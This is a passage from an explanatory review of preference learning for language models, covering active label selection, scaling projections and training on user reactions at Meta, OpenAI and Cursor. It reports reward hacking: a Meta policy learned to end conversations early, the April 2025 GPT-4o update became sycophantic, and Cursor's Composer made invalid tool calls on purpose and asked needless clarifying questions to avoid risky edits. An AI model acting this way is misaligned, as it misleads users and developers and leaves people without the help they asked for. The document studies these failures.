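*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* starts from a different intuition, that pairs with a small difference in reward are the most informative. A rule based only on the average prediction would rate A and B equally. Measuring disagreement between ensemble members helps to distinguish pairs the reward model hasn't learned to judge from pairs people disagree about, though only imperfectly when the members share a network.

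Two of the paper's examples use the reward model before it was trained on any labels. When asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the policy wrote "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." among its 16 responses. These formed the pair with the least disagreement, and the reward model would have learned almost nothing about the comment from comparing them. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral". For a question about a 1933 order on gold ownership, the least informative pair consisted of nearly identical sentences, while the responses in the most informative pair used different reasoning.

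Such near-duplicates can waste much of a labelling budget. If 13 of 16 responses gave one answer and the other three gave another, two responses picked at random would agree 68% of the time. Anthropic had tried to keep its comparisons varied by deploying several snapshots of the policy at once. Choosing among many responses from one policy can also keep comparisons varied, and it requires more computing instead of more labels.

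The ensemble is also small, adding well under 5% to the nine billion parameters because its members share the large network underneath. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles with similar uncertainty estimates, but they lowered a response's reward when the members disagreed, whereas here disagreement makes a response more likely to be labelled.

### Fresh labels or better pairs

Fresh labels and the choice of pairs both contributed to the tenfold saving. Plain online training did better than offline training, mainly because of fresh labels and frequent updates. Exploration did better still, mainly because of how it chose pairs.

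The researchers don't report a separate number for each, and the comparison isn't fully controlled. The exploring algorithm computed its main score with a small network of two hidden layers, each 1,024 units wide, while the other algorithms used a single linear layer. The larger network might have learned more from the same labels even with randomly chosen pairs.

The comparison also has no run that chose informative pairs from the starting policy's responses and then froze the reward model, so it's unclear whether good selection needs fresh responses. *RLTHF* (2025) offers some evidence from stored responses. It has GPT-4o label a whole dataset, then directs human annotation to a small part of it.

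On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, human annotations for 6% of the data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. A reward model trained on the fully labelled dataset reached 91.8%, so the 6% produced 87% of the possible gain. On Reddit summaries, 7% of the annotations produced 85% of the gain. Part of the reduction in human labelling comes from using GPT-4o's initial labels, and a reward model that is accurate on stored pairs may not stay accurate as the policy changes. Still, choosing what to label can clearly avoid a lot of human annotation, even when the responses are old.

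*AERO* (2026) later took up the same idea, using the spread of votes in an ensemble to decide which comparisons to send to an oracle, a labeller whose answers count as correct. Its experiments use Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters and compare the method with three other online algorithms, two of which also explore deliberately. Google DeepMind's algorithm is not among them, so the experiments test a related method rather than replicate the earlier work.

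### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would need only one million labels to match offline training on one billion. Nobody has trained a policy on a billion comparisons. The prediction comes from fitting the following formula to the measured win rates of each method and extending the curves:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the policy would win half its comparisons, and b sets how quickly its loss rate falls after that. Halving the loss rate takes about 100 times as many labels if b is 0.15, but only about ten times as many if b is 0.30. A method with a larger b therefore pulls further ahead as labels accumulate.

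The two published gains, ten times at 20,000 labels and 1,000 times at one million, imply that the fitted value of b is roughly 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If that ratio were 1.8 and the gain at 20,000 labels were still tenfold, the projected gain at one million would be about 230 times. At a ratio of 1.5, it would be about 70 times. Small errors in the fitted curves therefore change the projection a lot, and the offline curve has to be extended from 200,000 labels to one billion, 5,000 times as many.

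The formula also assumes that either method would eventually win every comparison if it had enough labels. Ackermann and colleagues' argument about distribution shift is a reason to doubt this for offline training. If offline training levelled off below the exploring method's win rate, no number of offline labels would be enough to match it. If exploration levelled off first, the gain would be smaller than projected. The Weekly Salt likewise considers the measured saving solid within the simulation but treats the thousandfold figure with more caution.

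An advantage that grows with the number of labels is plausible in theory. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed a version of DPO that collects new comparisons from the current policy in each round. They asked how many comparisons it takes to bring the policy's parameters within an error ε of the ideal. For a simplified class of policies, the number grows in proportion to log(1/ε) with fresh batches, but at least in proportion to 1/ε² when every comparison comes from the starting policy. Ignoring constants, the second number is about 43 times the first at an error of 0.1 and about 2,200 times at an error of 0.01.

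The reason is that each round improves the next round's data. A large enough first batch brings the policy closer to the ideal, so its new responses are more like the ideal policy's, and comparing them reveals more about the differences that still matter. Kim and colleagues' result requires fresh responses and large enough batches, but no deliberate exploration. But the required batch size depends on how poorly the starting policy covers the ideal policy's responses, and in the worst case it grows exponentially with the distance between the two policies.

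### How many rounds theory requires

Theorists have also studied how many times a learner must stop and collect new labels, which bears on the untested range between 64 and 25,600 labels. Their answers depend heavily on their assumptions, but most conclude that a learner needs far fewer updates than one for every 64 labels.

The simplest setting is a dueling bandit, in which a learner compares K fixed options in pairs and tries to avoid choosing bad ones. In *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022), the learner makes T comparisons in B rounds, seeing results only after each round. The upper bound on its total loss contains the factor T^(1/B), and no algorithm can avoid such a factor. With a million comparisons, the factor is 1,000 for two rounds, 10 for six and 2.7 for fourteen, so the first few rounds bring most of the benefit. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit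 Problem* (2022) summarises the result as showing that about log T rounds are enough for a near-optimal guarantee under suitable conditions.

Similar results exist for reinforcement learning more broadly. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from stored data, reports that under certain conditions a learner collecting T samples needs to change its data-collecting policy only about log T times to match current online algorithms. For 200,000 samples, the natural logarithm is about 12. But it also notes that existing algorithms still change policies almost as often as they collect data, so these results justify looking for better schedules more than they show how to design one.

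A language model has far more possible responses than a bandit problem has options, so theorists need a way to use one label to learn about other responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. To come within ε of the best policy, its algorithm needs about d log d rounds, each with a number of labels proportional to d/ε². Ignoring constants, that is about 23 rounds for ten features and about 6,900 for 1,000.

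In this analysis, the number of rounds depends on how complicated people's preferences are, not on the accuracy required. Halving the error takes batches four times as large but no extra rounds. In Kim and colleagues' result, by contrast, the batch size stays the same and each extra round reduces the error by a constant factor. They also describe a method that needs only two rounds if developers can plan comparisons that cover all the relevant features before training begins.

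The d log d result depends on exploration. In each round, one response comes from the current best policy and the other from an "enhancer", a policy designed to produce responses the reward model is uncertain about while staying fairly close to the best policy. Developers who already have a large and varied set of labels can draw the second response from a fixed reference policy instead.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that every response has a single score. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can't represent. The number of rounds then depends on the eluder coefficient, which measures how often a model fitted to everything seen so far can still mispredict new responses.

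The Google DeepMind researchers also reported an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two chat models from the same family, one with seven billion parameters and the other with two billion. Stored comparisons of the larger model's responses would therefore cover few of the responses that the smaller one writes.

In a test with a seven-billion-parameter policy and machine labels, Ye and colleagues used only three rounds. The resulting policy beat one trained offline with the same loss 78% of the time, as judged by the preference model that had supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, the online policy's win rate was 17.7% and the offline policy's was 9.4%. In the online version, one response in each pair was chosen by a tournament among four, so the gain reflects both fresh labels and better-chosen pairs, as in Google DeepMind's experiment.

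None of these theorems gives a number a developer could use, because nobody knows how many features human preferences have or what a language model's eluder coefficient is. But the theorems and the three-round test together make it doubtful that hundreds of updates are needed to gain most of the benefit of fresh labels.

### What the simulated labeller leaves out

In the simulation, labels arrive as soon as the policy has written its responses, whereas in OpenAI's 2019 system, human labels typically took about 30 minutes to come back. If each batch of 64 took that long and training waited for it, collecting 20,000 labels would take six and a half days and collecting a million would take almost 11 months. If each batch took five minutes, the limit in Rapidata's sample code, those times would fall to about 26 hours and 54 days.

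Developers could avoid much of the wait by keeping several batches open at once. Noukhovitch and colleagues' results suggest that slightly old responses do little harm. But the software would then choose new pairs before it had learned from the batches still open, so some labels would be redundant.

The simulator's standards also never change, whereas human labellers change their standards, tire and leave. The effects of such problems would be hard to remove from the online reward model, because it learns from each batch in turn. To remove a careless labeller's choices, developers would have to restore a version saved before the bad labels and repeat all the training since then, including the choice of pairs. They would also face the practical difficulties that led OpenAI to give up continuous labelling in 2019.

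The saving in labels is large enough to allow some extra checking. If three people judged each of 20,000 selected pairs, they would make 60,000 judgments, still less than a third of the 200,000 labels that offline training used. Majority votes reduce careless mistakes but can't remove real differences in taste.

Those differences may be a particular problem for methods that look for uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), researchers trained reward models for simulated control tasks, choosing comparisons by disagreement or at random. With synthetic labels, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives on most tasks when it chose comparisons by disagreement. With labels from crowdworkers, no method did better choosing by disagreement than at random.

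The researchers suspect that the crowdworkers had several distinct sets of preferences, which their reward models could not represent. All the methods also fitted these labels poorly, so the test is weak evidence of what selection could achieve with a better model. Robot and maze tasks also differ greatly from chat. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a tenfold saving with one consistent simulator will carry over to a mixed group of people.

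Finally, the simulator supplied both the labels and the basis for the win rates. A method that learns the simulator's preferences faster will also learn its quirks faster, and both will raise the score. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour. An independent judge, preferably human, could show whether this happened. The Weekly Salt adds that the saving might not carry over to stronger base models or a different mix of prompts.

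No research group appears to have repeated the four-way comparison with human labellers, but some of the methods may be in practical use. Benjamin Van Roy, who helped develop information-directed sampling, founded DeepMind's Efficient Agent Team, which works on reinforcement learning from less data. According to his Stanford University faculty profile, Google products use the team's technology to adapt language models to human feedback. The profile omits the names of the products and algorithms, and how often the reward models receive new labels.

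## User reactions as a continuing source of labels, 2025 and 2026

Developers request judgments of a model's outputs from paid labellers and simulators. They also get unpaid reactions from users of a deployed product, who might click a heart, keep a suggested line of code or complain. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, have all trained models on such reactions. The companies differ in how quickly the reactions reach the model and in whether they first train a reward model on them.

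### Hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users were still active in their second week. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

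About one response in a thousand gets a heart. The training data contained a million responses, and 100,000 of them had hearts. Collecting that many hearts at the usual rate takes about 100 million responses. Every response without a heart counted as a negative example, although most satisfied users never react.

Before using the reward model for training, the researchers checked it against past live tests. They scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the changes in how often real users gave hearts. But none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the researchers couldn't tell from this check whether the scores would stay reliable once a policy was optimised against them.

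The researchers then trained 70-billion-parameter policies against the frozen reward model and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A run of about 10,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four responses per prompt, produces about five million responses. If users had judged these directly, they would have given hearts to only about 5,000.

The three policies differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

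| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that rise is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller rise is 1% to 19%. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

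The last column of the table shows the reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a friendly conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policies trained on hearts learned to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The policy with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

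New labels might have corrected some of this, because users may not give hearts to goodbyes that come too early. But they would not have restored the lost helpfulness, since users did give more hearts to the less helpful policy. Han and colleagues didn't test refitting with new labels. They suggested counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's role-playing characters, used predicted user reactions only to help select responses for the policy to imitate. They decided against using the predictions as a direct reward because they found that users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer later. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Rates of positive reactions vary between kinds of conversation, so a reward model can score well by recognising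 romantic role-play, for instance, without judging the response.

Recent user traffic was still useful as a source of prompts. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the policy trained on the recent prompts.

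### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that training combines several reward signals with different weights, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

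An invented example shows how an added signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.8. With a weight of w on the thumbs signal, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.7 + 0.8w. When w exceeds 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total despite its lower primary score.

OpenAI has not published how old the clicks were or how it turned them into a reward. It almost certainly used a learned model, because users never see the new responses that the policy writes during training.

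OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and no evaluation before deployment measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

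By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to the company. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Fresher labels would probably not have prevented this. The live test before release had collected fresh reactions to the new policy's own responses, and they were favourable, so refitting a reward model to them would probably have strengthened the preference for flattery. In the invented example, newer clicks would make the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 more accurate, but the flattering answer would still score higher as long as users kept rewarding it.

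Feedback after the release helped OpenAI find the problem. The company spent two days monitoring usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but hasn't explained which of these were decisive. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and complaints from such a large group can reveal a fault that approval ratings miss.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and block releases over behavioural problems even when live tests look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. His comment is reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

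### Accepted suggestions at Cursor

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company began in 2025 to base the model's reward on whether programmers accepted these suggestions, without using a learned reward model.

They explain the idea with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

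0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the policy learns to make no suggestion when its confidence is lower. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a competitor of Cursor, used a separate predictor to decide whether to show a suggestion. The predictor calculated a score from 11 features of the situation, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's developers preferred to change the policy itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

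Their training algorithm needs reactions to the current policy's suggestions, so they have to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignored far fewer.

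Tab's traffic makes this possible. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. If it showed a suggestion for only one request in ten, users would make about 3.3 million decisions in that time, more than twice as many as Meta's annotators made for Llama 2 in 14 weeks. Christiano and colleagues needed a learned reward because people's time was expensive, but programmers accept or reject Tab's suggestions as part of their own work.

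Programmers also accept suggestions much more often than users give hearts. Meta needed about a million responses per policy to detect a 9.7% rise in hearts. If programmers accepted 30% of suggestions (an invented rate), about 2,300 suggestions per policy would be enough to detect the same relative rise with the same confidence.

### A new Composer every five hours

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle they collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, convert users' responses into rewards and update the model's weights. They then test the new version for regressions and release it if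 it passes.

Users typically react within an hour of an edit, and the short cycle keeps nearly all the data on-policy. The signal is noisy, so the researchers need large batches to make progress. They expect older data to make training harder and over-optimisation more likely, but they don't report a comparison with a slower cycle.

In live tests with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. The company has not published the full reward, or sample sizes and confidence intervals for these results. If dissatisfied messages count towards the reward, a learned proxy may still play a part, because software needs some rule or model to recognise them.

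Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways. The first involved the tool calls it uses to read files and run commands. The developers had at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on purpose to avoid a penalty when it was likely to fail a task. Under Tab's simple rule, for example, a real attempt with a 10% chance of success would receive an average reward of −0.15, while a discarded one would receive no penalty. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

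The other exploit was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many. The developers saw the share of responses with edits falling and changed the reward.

Both exploits came from the rules for turning reactions into numbers, not from an out-of-date reward model, so collecting more reactions under the same rules would have kept rewarding the exploits. But frequent releases let the developers see the behaviour in real use and correct the rules.

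Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who are trying to get work done will object. This is convincing for failures that users usually notice, such as a broken program. But a programmer may keep code with a hidden security flaw, and the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's live test liked it.

Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor was renamed Grok Build in November. Cursor's *Composer*, the model's product page, still lists real-time reinforcement learning among its announcements, but doesn't specify whether the current version, Composer 2.5, uses it.

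### Learning from what users write next

Clicks show whether a user liked an output but not what was wrong with it, which users often explain in their next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, users tried again and gave some feedback, such as a correction or a clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise. Written corrections are therefore far more common than Meta's hearts.

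In one method, a model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the other, a reward model takes a summary of the user's past preferences and picks the best and worst of 64 new answers. Ten people judged the results and preferred the two trained policies to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time.

The first method gained 23.4 points in a test based on real users' conversations when a reward model filtered out poor rewrites and prompts, but only 2.5 points without that filtering. Much of the benefit therefore depended on a model trained on other people's preferences. The variety of users also mattered, since conversations from 1,268 people produced a better policy than a similar amount of data from ten.

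These experiments used a fixed dataset. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with answers from a smaller Llama model, so the users' complaints were about different text. They expect major gains from a system that keeps learning from conversations with its latest version, but they didn't build one.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a language model on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. With the follow-up in its prompt, the model can better identify what it should have written, and training teaches it to write that without the follow-up. Training on WildChat conversations improved instruction-following without harming other abilities.

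Programmers' corrections can be even more specific, because programmers often write the right answer themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent that learns from these corrections. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the code on either side of the cursor. It then records what the programmer writes in between, until they move to another file or change the surrounding code. Another language model trims the result to a length that a programmer can check in seconds, and the completion model learns to produce it.

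Programmers accepted 25.7% of suggestions before this training and 35.7% after it. The system needs no reward model, but the code that programmers keep isn't always correct. It can also include earlier suggestions that they accepted without much thought, so the model may learn to repeat its own mistakes.

### User reactions and paid comparisons

The systems at Meta, OpenAI and Cursor use human reactions in quite different ways.

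| System | Users' signal | Time to reach the model | How it becomes a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | Unpublished | Frozen reward model |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Unpublished | Unpublished, almost certainly a learned model |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Fixed formula |
| Cursor Composer | Responses to the model's work | About five hours | Only partly published |

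All of them can collect far more reactions than a company could afford to buy as comparisons. But each reaction usually concerns a single output, while a paid labeller compares two answers to the same prompt. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and kept only one answer from each, marked as preferred or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. However, the original labellers had seen both answers before choosing, so the test doesn't show how well spontaneous reactions would work.

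Developers choose their paid labellers, but they don't choose which users react. A user who gives hearts to 1% of responses supplies ten times as many positive labels as an equally active user who gives them to 0.1%. At Meta, hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a policy trained on them learns mostly from those uses. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for this selection bias and for the lack of definite negative examples. Cursor Tab has less selection bias because programmers respond to each suggestion just by continuing to work, although its data still comes only from programmers who chose the product.

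As judges, users have the advantage of knowing what they wanted. But developers can't train or screen them as OpenAI did with its labellers in 2020, and some users deliberately give misleading feedback. Han and colleagues found that their reward model penalised justified refusals, because users seldom give a heart reaction when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing the examples that caused this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

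Random noise in labels is less of a problem for training than for testing. Nie and colleagues had three paid annotators judge each pair of responses. They trained one reward model on a randomly chosen vote per pair and another only on unanimous pairs. On a test set of unanimous pairs, both were about 71% accurate, up from 67% before training. On a test set of single votes, neither was more than about a percentage point better than the untrained model. Large numbers of noisy reactions may therefore train a reward model well enough, but developers need cleaner judgments to see whether it has improved.

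Paid labellers also know that they are producing training data, but someone who gives a heart to a kind message may not expect the click to influence later models. Han and colleagues used de-identified conversations under Meta's terms of service, and an internal review board judged the risk minimal. Accepting terms of service is much weaker consent than agreeing to do a labelling job. Users of a continuously trained product also test each new version and deal with its mistakes in their own work or private lives.

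Code and conversations can also contain secrets. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, engineers at Cursor discovered a potential problem in 2026 while developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent for SpaceX. Paid labelling projects can avoid much of this risk by using prompts written for the purpose, but these are less like what users ask.
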